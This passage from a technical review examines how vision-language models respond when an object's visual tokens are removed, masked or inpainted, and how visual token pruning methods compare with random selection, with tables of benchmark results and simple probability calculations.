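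Schaumlöffel and colleagues painted objects out of pictures and found that models still listed them in 27% to 45% of cases. When asked directly whether the object was there, the models wrongly said yes in 56% to 70% of cases, so the study's main experiments use lists. The yes-or-no losses in Neo and colleagues' study therefore describe the minority of pictures in which replacing the tokens changed the answer to no despite the model's tendency to say yes.

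The filters can also let in objects that a model could guess from the rest of the picture. A model may fail to name an object covered with noise because the noise disrupts its processing. It may also fail to name a painted-out cup because the table top painted in its place is evidence against a cup. When average tokens replace the cup instead, the model may still guess it from the surrounding kitchen. The 19% to 33% of objects that Schaumlöffel and colleagues' models named after the replacement may include such guesses, as well as objects recognised from traces in neighbouring tokens. An experimenter could separate the two by taking the tokens at the object's position from the edited picture and all the others from the original. If the model still named the cup, traces in the neighbouring tokens would be the likelier explanation.

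An earlier experiment had no such filter and found that models depended much less on the object. Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott (2021), in *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?*, studied five models that received a picture as 36 regions from an object detector, along with a caption. They hid the words for one object in the caption, such as "girl", and measured how well the model could fill them in. They then replaced the regions showing the girl with an average vector. The predictions got worse, but by much less than when they replaced every region.

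Part of the reason was leakage between the detector's overlapping regions. A region centred on a tennis racket could still show some of the girl, and the predictions got worse when Frank and colleagues also replaced regions that overlapped the object less. The rest of the caption also narrows down the missing word, so seeing the object matters less than it does when someone asks what is on the bench. We can't tell how much of the difference from the later studies is due to the missing filter, because the models and the task changed as well.

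## Answers that survive the removal of the object

The studies that replaced an object's tokens kept only pictures in which the model fails once the object is gone. Lan and colleagues applied no such filter, and most of the answers they tested stayed the same after the object was removed. They selected questions whose correct answer is yes from POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about everyday photographs, such as "Is there a baseball glove in the image?" GPT-5 extracted the name of the queried object, a detector drew a box around it, and SAM 2 traced its outline. Lan and colleagues then blacked out the pixels inside the outline, blacked out the whole box, or had Gemini 3 replace the object with an unrelated one. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model still answered yes.

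| Model | Intact | Outline black | Box black | Object swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 97 | 87 | 71 | 63 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96 | 83 | 59 | 50 |
| InternVL3 8B | 97 | 80 | 57 | 37 |
| Molmo 7B | 94 | 67 | 46 | not tested |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 93 | 75 | 44 | 27 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 99 | 94 | 84 | 34 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 96 | 90 | 74 | 35 |

Only 117 pictures remained after Lan and colleagues discarded failed detections and poor edits. The 95% confidence interval for LLaVA's 87% therefore runs from about 80% to 92%, and differences of a few points between models mean little.

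The appropriate answer also differs between the columns. When a black box covers the end of a catcher's arm, nobody can tell whether there is a glove underneath, and "yes" is a sensible guess, so the 71% is not an error rate. After a swap the right answer is no, so those yes answers are errors, as long as the edit worked and there is no second glove in the picture. Lan and colleagues checked the edits by hand. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* warns that generative editors may also change parts of the picture outside the target.

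The swap lowered the yes rate more than the black box did in all six models tested on both, and the difference was 50 points in Qwen3-VL 8B. A new object in the glove's place is evidence that there is no glove, whereas the box only removes the evidence for one.

Whether an answer survives also depends on the question. On MME, another benchmark with yes-or-no questions, the black box reduced the yes rate from 74% to 20% for LLaVA and from 83% to 28% for Qwen3-VL 32B.

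### A margin that shrinks while the answer stands

A yes-or-no answer hides any change that is too small to flip it. Lan and colleagues therefore also measured the margin between the two answers at the first word of the reply:

$$\Delta = \log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no})$$

The model gives yes a higher probability than no when $\Delta$ is above zero, and $e^{\Delta}$ is the odds of yes against no. The table covers 149 questions whose correct answer is yes. Lan and colleagues don't name the model that produced these figures.

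| Picture | Mean margin | Median margin | Odds at the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 4.56 | 5.12 | 167 to 1 |
| Outline black | 2.20 | 2.44 | 11 to 1 |
| Box black | 1.14 | 0.81 | 2.2 to 1 |
| Object swapped | 1.05 | 0.94 | 2.6 to 1 |
| Whole picture black | −0.14 | 0.00 | 1 to 1 |

Blacking out the object's pixels made the median odds of a "yes" about fifteen times lower, but they still favored "yes" by 11 to 1. The log-odds margin fell in 86% of the samples, and in 62% it fell by more than one unit, which cuts the odds by a factor of at least 2.7.

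Lan and colleagues conclude that these models rely on images in a "shallow" way, but the margins suggest a more specific explanation. The mean margin falls by 4.70 between the intact picture and the black one. Removing the object's pixels accounts for half of that drop (2.36), removing the rest of its box for another 1.06, and removing the rest of the picture for 1.28. A different order of removal might divide the total differently, but the object's pixels clearly matter to the model. The answer survives their removal because the remaining evidence keeps the margin above zero.

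A test with an open question supports the same conclusion. Lan and colleagues asked the model to list the most likely objects in the picture and measured the probability that the list would begin with the queried object's name. The swap reduced this probability by 79% on average. Even when the object was visible, its name had a median rank of only 85 among all possible first tokens, and they infer that the model represents the object weakly. This inference is doubtful, because a list can begin with only one of many objects, or with a word such as "the".

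### Adding "unknown" as an answer

A model might answer yes about a hidden object only because yes and no are the only permitted answers. To test this, Lan and colleagues added "unknown" as an option. With three quarters of the picture black, none of the seven models chose "unknown" more than 9% of the time. With the whole picture black, six never chose it, and InternVL3 chose it 11% of the time. The answer became common only in two of the models, under heavy noise.

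The option to answer "unknown" therefore made little difference on black images, but Lan and colleagues tried it only on images they had degraded as a whole. It would be most useful when a mask hides just the queried object. If a model then switched from "yes" to "unknown", its original "yes" was probably a guess about what lay behind the mask. If it still answered "yes", it would be treating the rest of the scene as sufficient evidence.

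### Why the model still answers yes

Four explanations have been proposed for the surviving answers: the model may have a general bias towards yes, recognise the object's silhouette, infer the object from the scene, or follow a language prior.

A general bias towards yes does not explain the data well. Six of the seven models answered no to almost every question when the whole picture was black and "unknown" was an allowed answer. This is a weak test, since a black picture is reasonable evidence that nothing is there. But on intact photographs, LLaVA wrongly answered yes for only 4% of absent objects.

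Schaumlöffel and colleagues found that models reported painted-out objects much more often when a question named the object than when it asked them to list what was in the image. Naming an object evidently makes models more likely to say yes when the object would fit the scene.

The silhouette probably contributes. In all seven models, the yes rate was 10 to 31 points lower when the whole box was black than when only the outline was. This gap may overstate the silhouette's effect, because the box also covers some of the surroundings, such as the hand holding the glove.

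*BEAF* (Moon, Nam and colleagues, 2024) used the inpainting model LaMa to remove objects, including their silhouettes, from 500 COCO photographs. Each edit removed all objects of one category, which gave 1,727 edited pictures. Human annotators then repaired edits that had left shadows or fragments, such as a cat's tail. LLaVA-1.5 7B said the object was there in 93.9% of cases before the edit and 61.4% after it, compared with 96.4% and 72.2% for the 13B version. The edits did little damage to the rest of the picture, since the 7B model changed only 5.6% of its answers about other objects.

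So most of LLaVA's yes answers don't depend on a silhouette, though they do seem to depend on a suitable scene. The same 7B model answered yes for 4% of absent objects on POPE and 61% of the painted-out ones. Both benchmarks use COCO photographs, but the painted-out objects had been in the scene, so they were likely to fit what was left of it. Reliance on the scene also varies between models. Shikra, whose training included object locations, went from 83.9% yes answers to 31.6% on the same edits.

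Much more capable models make similar errors when the context is strong enough. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) removed an expected part, such as an airplane's engines, from the object in each of 118 pictures. They asked ten models whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. On the intact pictures, the models called the part visible at least 93% of the time. After the edit, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered "not visible" in 75.4% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 57.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 44.1%. Most of Claude's errors were "visible but hard to see", which it answered in 39.8% of cases, while it answered "clearly visible" in 16.1%.

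Guo and colleagues also gave the models the output of a simulated object detector that had not found the part. When the models saw this output before answering, nine of the ten became more accurate, each by less than 18 points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro became slightly less accurate. Two of the models did substantially better on an older benchmark that includes loosely associated objects, such as cups at a juice stall. The two benchmarks differ in other ways too, but we would expect this result if the errors come from associations between things that usually appear together.

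A language prior alone can't explain the surviving answers, because they should then also survive when the whole picture is black. However, the scene may trigger associations that the language model has learned, and these could override what the vision encoder has registered. *NoLan* (2026) offers some evidence for this. For POPE questions on which LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated, it compared the encoder's representations of the image and of the object's name. In 83% of cases, this comparison alone was enough to tell correctly whether the object was present, so the encoder often had information that contradicted the answer. But the comparison uses CLIP's summary of the whole image, while LLaVA's language model receives vectors for separate patches, which may not carry the same information in a usable form.

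### Spatial relations without the object's tokens

Scene context can suggest that a glove is present, but it is less obvious how it could show whether a mug is to the left or right of a bowl. Yet most such answers survived when Liu and colleagues replaced an object's tokens in *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, as described earlier. Their photographs come from *What's "up" with vision-language models?* (Kamath, Hessel and Chang, 2023), which shows the same objects in several arrangements. Because only the arrangement changes, the answer can't be inferred from the objects' names.

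In the table, the target is the object whose position the question asks about, and the reference is the object it is compared with. All figures are percentages for Qwen2.5-VL 7B.

| Tokens replaced with an average token | Share of all tokens | Box score for the target | Relation accuracy | Relation accuracy, same number of random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 84.5 | 96.1 | – |
| Target without its outermost layer | 2.2 | 84.6 | 95.9 | 96.0 |
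| Whole target | 4.2 | 19.6 | 94.8 | 95.4 |
| Target and one ring | 6.7 | 2.6 | 89.7 | 94.5 |

With 614 photographs, the 1.3-point loss from replacing the whole target amounts to about eight photographs, only about four more than with random tokens. With the ring added, the model gets about 39 fewer photographs right than it does with the intact pictures. Replacing the reference gave a similar pattern. The reference's box score fell from 86.6% to 25.6%, while relation accuracy fell only to 95.8%, or to 92.8% with a ring.

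A rough estimate of the target's position could be enough to get the relation right but not to score on the box. If a predicted box is the right size but shifted sideways by half its width, the overlap is half a box and the combined area is one and a half, so the IoU is one third. This is below the lowest of the score's three thresholds, 0.5, but the box would usually still be on the correct side of the bowl.

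It is less clear where the model's rough estimate of the target's position comes from once the target's tokens are gone. One likely source is traces of the target in the neighbouring tokens, which would explain why removing the ring of tokens around it does more harm. Another likely source is the reference object's position in the frame. If the photographer centred the pair, a bowl on the right suggests a mug on the left.

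The third possible source is the compact block of identical average tokens, which could itself mark where the target was. The design doesn't rule this out, because the random tokens in the control are scattered and form no block that could mark a location. The filter with painted-out objects doesn't help either, because it tests whether the model can detect the target without its pixels, not whether it can still name the relation. Liu and colleagues did ask about relations in painted-out pictures when they studied individual attention heads, but they used at most 50 pairs per model and kept only those in which removing the object had made the answer worse. These pairs therefore can't be used to estimate how often the rest of the picture is enough to name the relation.

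Another of their experiments makes the block a more plausible explanation. They used attention knockout to stop the text from attending to the object's positions at any layer. In LLaVA-1.5 13B, this lowered relation accuracy towards chance, whereas replacing the tokens had lowered it by at most 1.3 points. The text could still attend to the neighbouring tokens and any traces of the object in them. If those traces had been enough to preserve accuracy after the replacement, they should have been enough here too. After the replacement, however, the text could also attend to the average tokens at the object's positions. The comparison isn't conclusive, because a knockout that covered both objects at once would also have hidden the reference.

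Moving the block would directly test whether the model uses it as a marker. An experimenter could fill the target's positions with tokens from the painted-out picture, then place a block of average tokens on the opposite side of the reference. If the model's answers moved with the block, the model had been using it, and if they stayed the same, the information came from elsewhere.

### Accuracy that has no room to fall

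LLaVA-1.5 7B's relation accuracy changed by less than half a point in this study's reported tests, but that doesn't show it is more robust than Qwen2.5-VL. The small change is a floor effect. The model was already at chance, which is 25% for four options, so losing evidence couldn't make it worse.

The 13B version started at 40.2%, which leaves some room, but not much. To compare models with different starting points, we can calculate how much of the accuracy above chance a removal takes away. With $a_0$ as the accuracy before removal, $a_1$ the accuracy after it and $c$ the chance level, this is

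$$\frac{a_0 - a_1}{a_0 - c}$$

When Liu and colleagues replaced the reference and one ring, the 13B model lost 3.9 points of accuracy and Qwen2.5-VL lost 3.3. These losses are 26% of the 13B model's accuracy above chance and 5% of Qwen2.5-VL's. This measure can't be used for the 7B model because its accuracy above chance is about zero.

Even a 25% baseline may be too low. About a third of the photographs show only left and right, although the question also offers "on" and "under". The others show four relations. If the relations are equally common within each group, a model that always answers "left of" would be right on half of the first group and a quarter of the second, or 33% overall. The 13B model scores only seven points above that.

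Saturation causes a similar problem. When the odds of a yes are 167 to 1, removing the object can greatly weaken the evidence without changing the answer, as the margins in Lan and colleagues' experiment show.

### Why removal destroys identification in other studies

The large losses in the token-replacement studies and the surviving answers here come largely from different cases. Filtering Lan and colleagues' pictures by the same principle would keep only those in which blacking out the object's outline changed LLaVA's answer from yes to no. About ten of every 97 yes answers would remain, and removal would change all of them by construction. In the other 87, the silhouette and the scene were enough for LLaVA to answer yes.

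Whether an answer survives also depends on the type of question. Liu and colleagues also filtered out photographs in which the model detected the target without its pixels, yet relation answers on the remaining photographs survived. A question about where the mug stands presupposes that there is a mug, so the model only has to infer its location, which it may be able to do from cues that would not let it recognise a mug.

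### What a surviving answer says about the evidence

When an answer survives a removal, the removed content was not necessary for that answer, given everything that remained. This doesn't show that the model ignored the content while it was there. In Vilas and colleagues' experiment, LLaVA named 71% of objects with no scene around them, so it can often identify an object without context. If it also answers yes when only the context is left, either source can be sufficient, and the surviving answer doesn't show which one the model used on the intact picture.

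An unchanged answer is more informative when the same removal has a large effect on something else. Qwen2.5-VL's box score fell when the target's tokens were replaced, which shows that the replacement removed information the model normally uses. Without such a check, an unchanged answer could mean that the removal had failed.

To find out which source influences a model's answers more when both are available, an experimenter has to make them disagree. In Lan and colleagues' swaps, the scene suggests a glove but the pixels show something else. Qwen3-VL 4B answered no in 73% of these pictures and LLaVA in 37%, so the scene had more influence on LLaVA's answers. The opposite test would be to put a glove somewhere unexpected, such as a bathroom sink, and ask the model whether it is there.

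## Token pruning and the redundancy of visual tokens

Replacing the dozen tokens that cover a small object often stops a model from naming it. Yet engineers can speed up a model by deleting three quarters of its visual tokens, even at random, and lose only a few per cent of its benchmark accuracy. In *Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wen, Gao and colleagues (2025) cut LLaVA-NeXT's visual tokens from 2,880 to 320, which shortened a test run from 36 minutes to 18.

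Token pruning amounts to a very large removal experiment, although it wasn't designed to study evidence. The experimenter keeps a set of tokens $S$, deletes the rest and checks whether $v(S)$ stays close to $v(N)$. This tests whether the kept tokens are sufficient, whereas replacing an object's tokens tests whether they are necessary. The score is usually accuracy over a whole benchmark, so a good result means the kept tokens were enough for most questions but doesn't identify those questions.

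### Keeping tokens that receive attention or tokens that differ

Pruning methods fall into two main families. One keeps the tokens that receive the most attention. This family began with FastV, introduced in *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2* (2024). FastV runs the first two layers of the language model with all the visual tokens, ranks them by the attention they receive from the last token of the prompt, and deletes the lowest-ranked share. It was motivated by the finding that, in the deeper layers, the fixed instructions at the start of the prompt received 85% of all attention, and each of their tokens received 472 times as much as an image token.

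The other family keeps tokens that differ from each other. *DivPrune* (2025) looks for the set of $k$ tokens whose two most similar members are as far apart as possible:

$$S^* = \arg\max_{|S|=k}\; \min_{i \neq j \in S}\left(1 - \frac{x_i \cdot x_j}{\|x_i\|\,\|x_j\|}\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector of token $i$. If two patches of sky have almost the same vector, DivPrune normally keeps only one of them. DART starts from a few pivot tokens and keeps the tokens least similar to them. A third variant maximises the determinant of the matrix of similarities between the chosen tokens. For two tokens with similarity $s$, this determinant is $1 - s^2$, which is zero for exact copies.

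These methods assume that tokens with different vectors carry different information. *Centering before Pruning* (2026) points out that visual tokens share a large component, which weakens the methods' measures of difference by making all tokens look alike. Suppose every token is the sum of a shared vector of length 3 and an individual vector of length 1, with all of these vectors at right angles to one another. Any two tokens then have a cosine similarity of 0.9. Subtracting the shared vector reduces it to zero.

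### Random choice as a baseline

Wen and colleagues compared pruning methods with choosing tokens at random. The table shows LLaVA-1.5 7B's remaining performance as a percentage of its score with all 576 tokens, averaged over eight benchmarks.

| How the tokens were chosen | 144 kept | 64 kept |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| By averaging neighbouring tokens | 96.4 | 87.6 |
| FastV | 89.8 | 78.2 |
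| FastV within small windows | 93.2 | 87.2 |
| FastV reversed, keeping the least attended | 70.8 | 61.8 |

FastV did worse than random selection because its ranking depends on position as well as content. Over 8,910 POPE questions, tokens near the end of the visual sequence, which represent the bottom of the picture, received much more attention and survived far more often. To test this explanation, Wen and colleagues made FastV keep a fixed number of tokens in each small window. This closed 3.4 points of its 5.2-point gap with random selection at 144 tokens, and 9.0 points of the 10.9-point gap at 64.

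Even with its tokens spread out, though, FastV did no better than random choice, so using attention to pick the tokens added no benefit on average. Attention isn't meaningless, since the reversed version, which keeps the least attended tokens, clearly did poorly. Some of that loss, however, may come from keeping the top of the picture instead of the bottom.

The bias takes a different form in Qwen2.5-VL 7B. Jia, Tang and Yang (2026), in *S2Prune*, recorded the positions of the tokens FastV kept across 1,000 questions. Nearly 58% came from the outer two rows and columns, which make up 30.6% of the grid. Averaging over so many images should cancel out the positions of particular objects, so this preference must come mostly from the method and the model. With 64 tokens, selection on a uniform grid beat random selection on four of five benchmarks.

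Comparisons with random choice also depend on where the tokens are deleted. InternVL3 8B averaged 70.0 with all its visual tokens. *Can Visual Input Be Compressed?* (2025) kept a third of them, and the average fell to 64.7 with random deletion before the language model but only to 67.1 with random deletion inside it, because early layers had already passed on some of the deleted tokens' content. FastV, which scored 66.2, also deletes tokens inside the language model, so a fair baseline for it is 67.1 rather than 64.7.

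Lan and colleagues deleted random visual tokens before they reached the language model and measured accuracy on POPE. With 75% of the tokens removed, LLaVA-1.5 7B and Qwen3-VL 4B lost only about 3%. Qwen3-VL 32B and Gemma 3 12B didn't decline steadily, and both were slightly more accurate with a quarter of the tokens removed than with all of them. Lan and colleagues suggest that the tokens may carry redundant information, that POPE may need only a coarse view of the image, or that the language prior may supply the answers. The language prior can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy fell to near chance when they removed the image.

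### Why a small object survives random pruning

A short calculation reconciles these results with the experiments on objects. If each token survives with probability $q$, an object that covers $m$ tokens disappears completely with probability

$$(1-q)^m$$

| Tokens covering the object or detail | One token in four kept | One token in nine kept |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 79% |
| 12 | 3% | 24% |
| 46 | under 0.001% | 0.4% |

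The 12-token object is about the size of those that Neo and colleagues studied, and the 46-token object is about the average size in Schaumlöffel and colleagues' LLaVA experiments. Random pruning that keeps a quarter of the tokens leaves a 12-token cup with three on average, while object ablation always removes all twelve. A model that can name a cup from three scattered tokens will do well under random pruning and badly under ablation, so the two findings don't conflict.

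The calculation treats the tokens as independent, but keeping exactly 144 of 576 tokens only changes the result for the 12-token object from 3.2% to 3.0%. The similarity to the 3% loss on POPE is a coincidence, since half of POPE's questions are about absent objects and the objects that are present vary in size.

Two simplifications matter more. One surviving token may not be enough to recognise a cup, and if the model needs at least two, the failure rate for a 12-token object rises from 3% to 16%. But the encoder copies some information into neighbouring tokens, so the model may still recognise a cup after pruning removes all of the cup's own tokens.

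### Where redundancy ends

The 2-token row of the table suggests that pruning should do the most harm when the answer depends on something tiny, and printed text is the clearest case. In *What Kind of Visual Tokens Do We Need?*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2025) deleted random tokens from LLaVA-NeXT 8B. Deleting half the tokens barely changed its score on GQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, which fell from 65.4 to 65.0. On DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents, the score fell from 78.2 to 61.5 with half the tokens deleted, to 48.4 with 70% deleted, and to 27.6 with 90% deleted.

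We can use these losses to estimate roughly how large the evidence is. If every lost answer meant that one necessary detail had disappeared completely, the three DocVQA scores would correspond to details about 2.2, 2.7 and 4.1 tokens wide. The estimates differ, so the assumption doesn't hold exactly, but all three are much smaller than a 12-token object.

Other models and pruning methods show the same contrast. *Script* (2025) provides the InternVL3 results in the table below. OCRBench tests reading, AI2D has questions about science diagrams, and TextVQA has questions about text in photographs. ScienceQA and MMMU contain school and university questions with pictures. Scores are percentages before and after pruning.

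| Model | Method | Tokens kept | Reading test | Other test | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B | Random | 10% | DocVQA: 78.2 to 27.6 | GQA: 65.4 to 60.6 | Jiang and colleagues |
| InternVL3 8B | FastV | 256 of 1,280 | OCRBench: 85.3 to 63.2 | AI2D: 85.3 to 82.2 | *Script* |
| InternVL3 8B | DivPrune | 256 of 1,280 | OCRBench: 85.3 to 47.7 | AI2D: 85.3 to 80.9 | *Script* |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | FastV | 32 of 576 | TextVQA: 80.8 to 34.1 | ScienceQA: 87.6 to 73.2 | Jia and colleagues |
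| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | FastV | 40 of 729 | OCRBench: 49.7 to 8.0 | MMMU: 45.3 to 42.0 | Jia and colleagues |

Attention is a better guide to which tokens to keep for reading text than it was on average in Wen and colleagues' tests. With 90% of LLaVA-NeXT's visual tokens removed, FastV, which selects tokens by attention, scored 53.5 on TextVQA, while random selection scored 31.7. DivPrune may do poorly on OCRBench because it selects dissimilar tokens. Two tokens from the same line of print can have similar vectors but represent different letters, so removing one as a duplicate loses part of a word.

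Visual tokens are even less redundant in a model built to compress text. DeepSeek-OCR represents a page with far fewer visual tokens than the text itself would need. *RTPrune* (2026) reports that deleting a random 25% of them lowered the model's overall document-conversion score from 84.9 to 57.2. Performance at drawing boxes around objects also collapses under pruning, but part of that loss comes from disturbed position IDs.

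Redundancy also depends on how the model produces its answer. *A Comprehensive Study on Visual Token Redundancy* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested pruning on diffusion-based assistants, which fill in a masked answer over several rounds instead of writing it from left to right. When FastV deleted half of LLaDA-V's tokens in the first round, the model's score on questions about charts fell from 77.7 to 15.6. In Jiang and colleagues' earlier tests, deleting half the tokens with FastV lowered LLaVA-NeXT's chart score only from 69.3 to 67.6. But LLaDA-V still scored 64.8 with DivPrune, so most of the drop came from FastV's choice of tokens and not from a general lack of redundancy.

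### Redundant tokens or questions that hardly need the image

In the last row of the table, the same pruning destroyed LLaVA-OneVision's ability to read but lowered its MMMU score by only 3.3 points. Forty tokens may contain nearly all the visual information that MMMU requires, or the model may have been getting most of its MMMU answers from the text.

Jia and colleagues don't report a score with no visual tokens, which this comparison needs as a control. Adjusting for chance doesn't replace that control, because a model can do better than chance without the picture by eliminating implausible options. On MMMU, where most questions have four options and guessing scores roughly 25%, the model lost about 16% of its accuracy above that level. On OCRBench, where guessing scores almost nothing, it lost 84%.

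Li and colleagues tested LLaDA-V with a method that removes every visual token at one layer. Its ScienceQA score fell from 89.8 to 72.9, and its chart score fell from 77.7 to 4.2. A little visual content may have reached the text tokens before that layer, but the chart score suggests not much did. Most of the ScienceQA score evidently doesn't depend on the picture, so a pruning method could keep almost no useful tokens and still score well on it.

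For MMMU, the stronger evidence comes from comparing models. *EntropyPrune* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied FastV to LLaVA-NeXT 7B, keeping 320 of 2,880 visual tokens. The OCRBench score halved from 43.7 to 21.8, while the MMMU score rose from 28.0 to 29.3. The MMMU score started so close to chance that it had almost no room to fall. Qwen2.5-VL 7B started at 58.0 on MMMU and dropped to 42.7 with a quarter of its visual tokens. A model that can use the pictures in MMMU therefore does score lower when their tokens are pruned.

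This result varies across studies, though. Jia and colleagues found that the same model's score fell only from 51.7 to 51.2 when FastV kept 22% of its tokens. They had resized every image to 672 by 672 pixels, which may have removed fine detail before pruning and would be consistent with their lower starting score. The small drop in LLaVA-OneVision most likely reflects questions that need little from the picture, or pictures the model couldn't use even before pruning. The drop is weak evidence that the 689 deleted tokens were copies of the 40 that remained.

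### Different selections with similar accuracy

If many tokens carry the same information, different pruning methods should be able to keep different tokens and do equally well. Song, Ham and colleagues (2026) tested this on LLaVA-1.5 7B in *How Reliable Is Visual Token Selection?*. One method kept the tokens that received the most attention from the encoder's summary token. The other chose tokens using the determinant described earlier, with extra weight for tokens relevant to the question. They measured overlap by IoU, the number of tokens in both selections divided by the number in at least one.

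| Benchmark | 128 kept: attention | Diversity | IoU | 64 kept: attention | Diversity | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA | 52.8 | 52.6 | 0.39 | 52.1 | 51.7 | 0.26 |
| VQAv2 | 76.2 | 76.6 | 0.34 | 73.2 | 75.4 | 0.20 |
| MMBench | 62.5 | 63.1 | 0.39 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 0.22 |
| GQA | 58.5 | 59.8 | 0.30 | 55.6 | 58.7 | 0.18 |

Song and colleagues describe the selections as largely disjoint, which is an overstatement for the larger sets. An IoU of 0.30 to 0.39 means that the two methods shared about 59 to 72 of their 128 tokens. With 64 tokens each, they shared about 20 to 26. Two random selections would share about 28 tokens at the larger size and about 7 at the smaller.

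Because the two methods' selections overlap, a common core of tokens could account for most of the performance. Keeping only the shared tokens, or running one method on the tokens that the other had rejected, would test this. Song and colleagues come close to the second test elsewhere in the paper. On GQA, the full model scored 61.9. It scored 58.5 with only the 128 most attended tokens, and also 58.5 when the 128 most attended tokens were deleted and the other 448 kept. If both tests ranked tokens by the same attention scores, as seems likely, the two sets share no tokens, yet each supports nearly the full score.

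Selection methods with similar accuracy can succeed on different questions. Song and colleagues compared individual GQA answers with 64 tokens kept. The diversity method was right on 8.1% of questions that the attention method got wrong, and the reverse was true for 5.3%, so their correctness differed on 13.4% of questions. Two runs of the attention method, with different image changes used to estimate its stability, differed on only 2.4%. Without any pruning, mild changes to the whole image altered correctness on 4.3% to 5.6% of questions. Many questions have more than one sufficient set of tokens, but for a noticeable minority the answer depends on which tokens are kept.

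#### Harmless changes to the image

The same study tested whether one method keeps the same tokens when the picture changes in ways that shouldn't matter, such as a different padding colour, slight noise or a lower resolution. These changes were harmless on average, as the model's overall accuracy on GQA stayed between 62.0% and 62.3%. In a sports photograph, tokens on players, a ball and banners kept their high attention, but attention to less informative regions fluctuated, and these regions sometimes ranked high in only one version of the picture.

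Song and colleagues measured a token's instability as the standard deviation of its attention across several altered copies of the image, divided by the mean of that attention. Among tokens with similar average attention, deleting the unstable ones did less harm than deleting the stable ones, and the gap grew as fewer tokens remained. A single attention map can therefore give the same rank to a token that matters and one that happened to score high on that version of the image.

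The instability has limits. About 70% of the 64 most attended tokens were still in the top 64 after the changes, which is much more than the 30% to 41% shared by the two pruning methods. Deleting highly attended tokens also did far more damage than deleting random ones:

| Tokens left (GQA accuracy) | Most attended deleted | Random tokens deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 448 | 58.5 | 61.4 |
| 320 | 54.1 | 60.6 |
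| 192 | 50.4 | 60.1 |
| 64 | 38.7 | 55.2 |

The pattern held when the tokens were chosen on the original picture and deleted from an altered one. Yet keeping the 64 most attended tokens gave 55.6, barely more than the 55.2 for 64 random ones. Highly attended tokens carry useful information, but many of them carry the same information, so a random sample that includes a few does almost as well.

Song and colleagues' own method, CoRePruner, combines diverse tokens with tokens that receive high and stable attention. LLaVA-1.5 retained 95.0% of its average performance with 32 of its 576 visual tokens, but the method requires encoding four extra versions of each picture. Weighting attention by stability helped only slightly, for example raising the GQA score with 64 tokens from 58.6 to 59.0. On POPE, the model scored higher with 32 tokens (88.0) than with all 576 (85.9), so this benchmark can't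 measure how much visual information the pruning removed.

### Single-token effects and pruning scores

This kind of redundancy leaves any one token with almost no effect. In the earlier two-token example, either token was enough to raise the probability by 0.8, so each had a leave-one-out effect of zero and a Shapley value of 0.4. If an object has 12 such tokens, each has a Shapley value of only 0.067, which sampling noise could easily obscure.

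Averaging over random masks, as RISE does, helps only if the masks hide enough. A token makes a difference only when the other eleven are hidden. If each token stays visible with probability $q$, the average effect of showing one of them is

$$0.8\,(1-q)^{11}$$

This is 0.0004 when half the tokens are visible and 0.034 when a quarter are. Heavier masks make redundant evidence easier to detect, but they also make the input less like the training data. Grouping the tokens by object or region avoids this trade-off when the experimenter has a good idea of which tokens belong together.

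The scores from a pruning method don't measure which tokens are evidence for an answer, though they take little compute and already rank every token. DivPrune doesn't use the prompt, so it keeps the same tokens whether the user asks about a man's hat or the weather. If a building has twenty identical windows, DivPrune may delete most of their tokens as duplicates, even when the user asks how many windows there are.

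Scores that take the question into account have problems too. FastV's ranking favours certain positions in every picture. Song and colleagues had to reverse the sign of their relevance score for LLaVA because similarity between a patch and the question is often higher in the background than on the object the question is about. The reversed score works for pruning, which only requires a useful set of tokens, but a map of the original similarities would highlight the wrong part of the picture.

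A pruned set of tokens can still serve as evidence about a particular answer if the experimenter tests that answer directly. If the answer stays the same with only the selected tokens but changes without the picture, the set is sufficient for that answer under that method of removal. The next step is to delete the selected tokens from the full picture and run the model again. If the answer still stays the same, the remaining tokens contain at least one other sufficient set, so the selection shows where some of the available evidence is but not which evidence the model used.

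## Removing visual tokens at different depths of the language model

Researchers can also remove visual tokens partway through the language model. By then, the question's tokens may already contain information from the image, so the answer can stay the same even though it came from the image. Removing the visual tokens at layer 16, for example, tests only whether the model still needs them from that layer on.

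### A score for one token at one layer

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random*, measured how much information each visual token still offers at each layer. They run the first $i$ layers with the whole picture, then remove every visual token except token $k$ and record the probability of the correct answer's first token. They then repeat the run with token $k$ removed as well. If $v_i(S)$ is the probability when only the visual tokens in $S$ remain after layer $i$, the score is

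$$I_i(k) = v_i(\{k\}) - v_i(\varnothing)$$

Wu and colleagues describe this as the change in probability when a token is removed, but it is the effect of adding one part when all the others are absent. The leave-one-out effect would be $v_i(N) - v_i(N \setminus \{k\})$. Even with every part removed, the text's hidden states still contain whatever image information reached them in the first $i$ layers.

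As in the earlier two-token example, the leave-one-out effect misses tokens that can replace each other, and this score misses tokens that only work together. The score also comes from an unusual input, which has one visual token instead of LLaVA-1.5's normal 576.

In an appendix, Wu and colleagues compared the two measures by pruning LLaVA-1.5 7B at its third layer. Keeping the tokens with the highest scores worked as well as, or better than, keeping those with the largest leave-one-out effects, especially when few tokens remained. Wu and colleagues attribute this to redundancy among the visual tokens.

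### The layer after which visual tokens are not needed

In the first seven layers of LLaVA-1.5 7B, the scores differ widely between tokens. In a baseball photograph, the high scores cluster around the player and the grass scores low. The differences start to shrink at the ninth layer, and by the sixteenth every token scores close to zero. Wu and colleagues call the layer where this happens the "information horizon".

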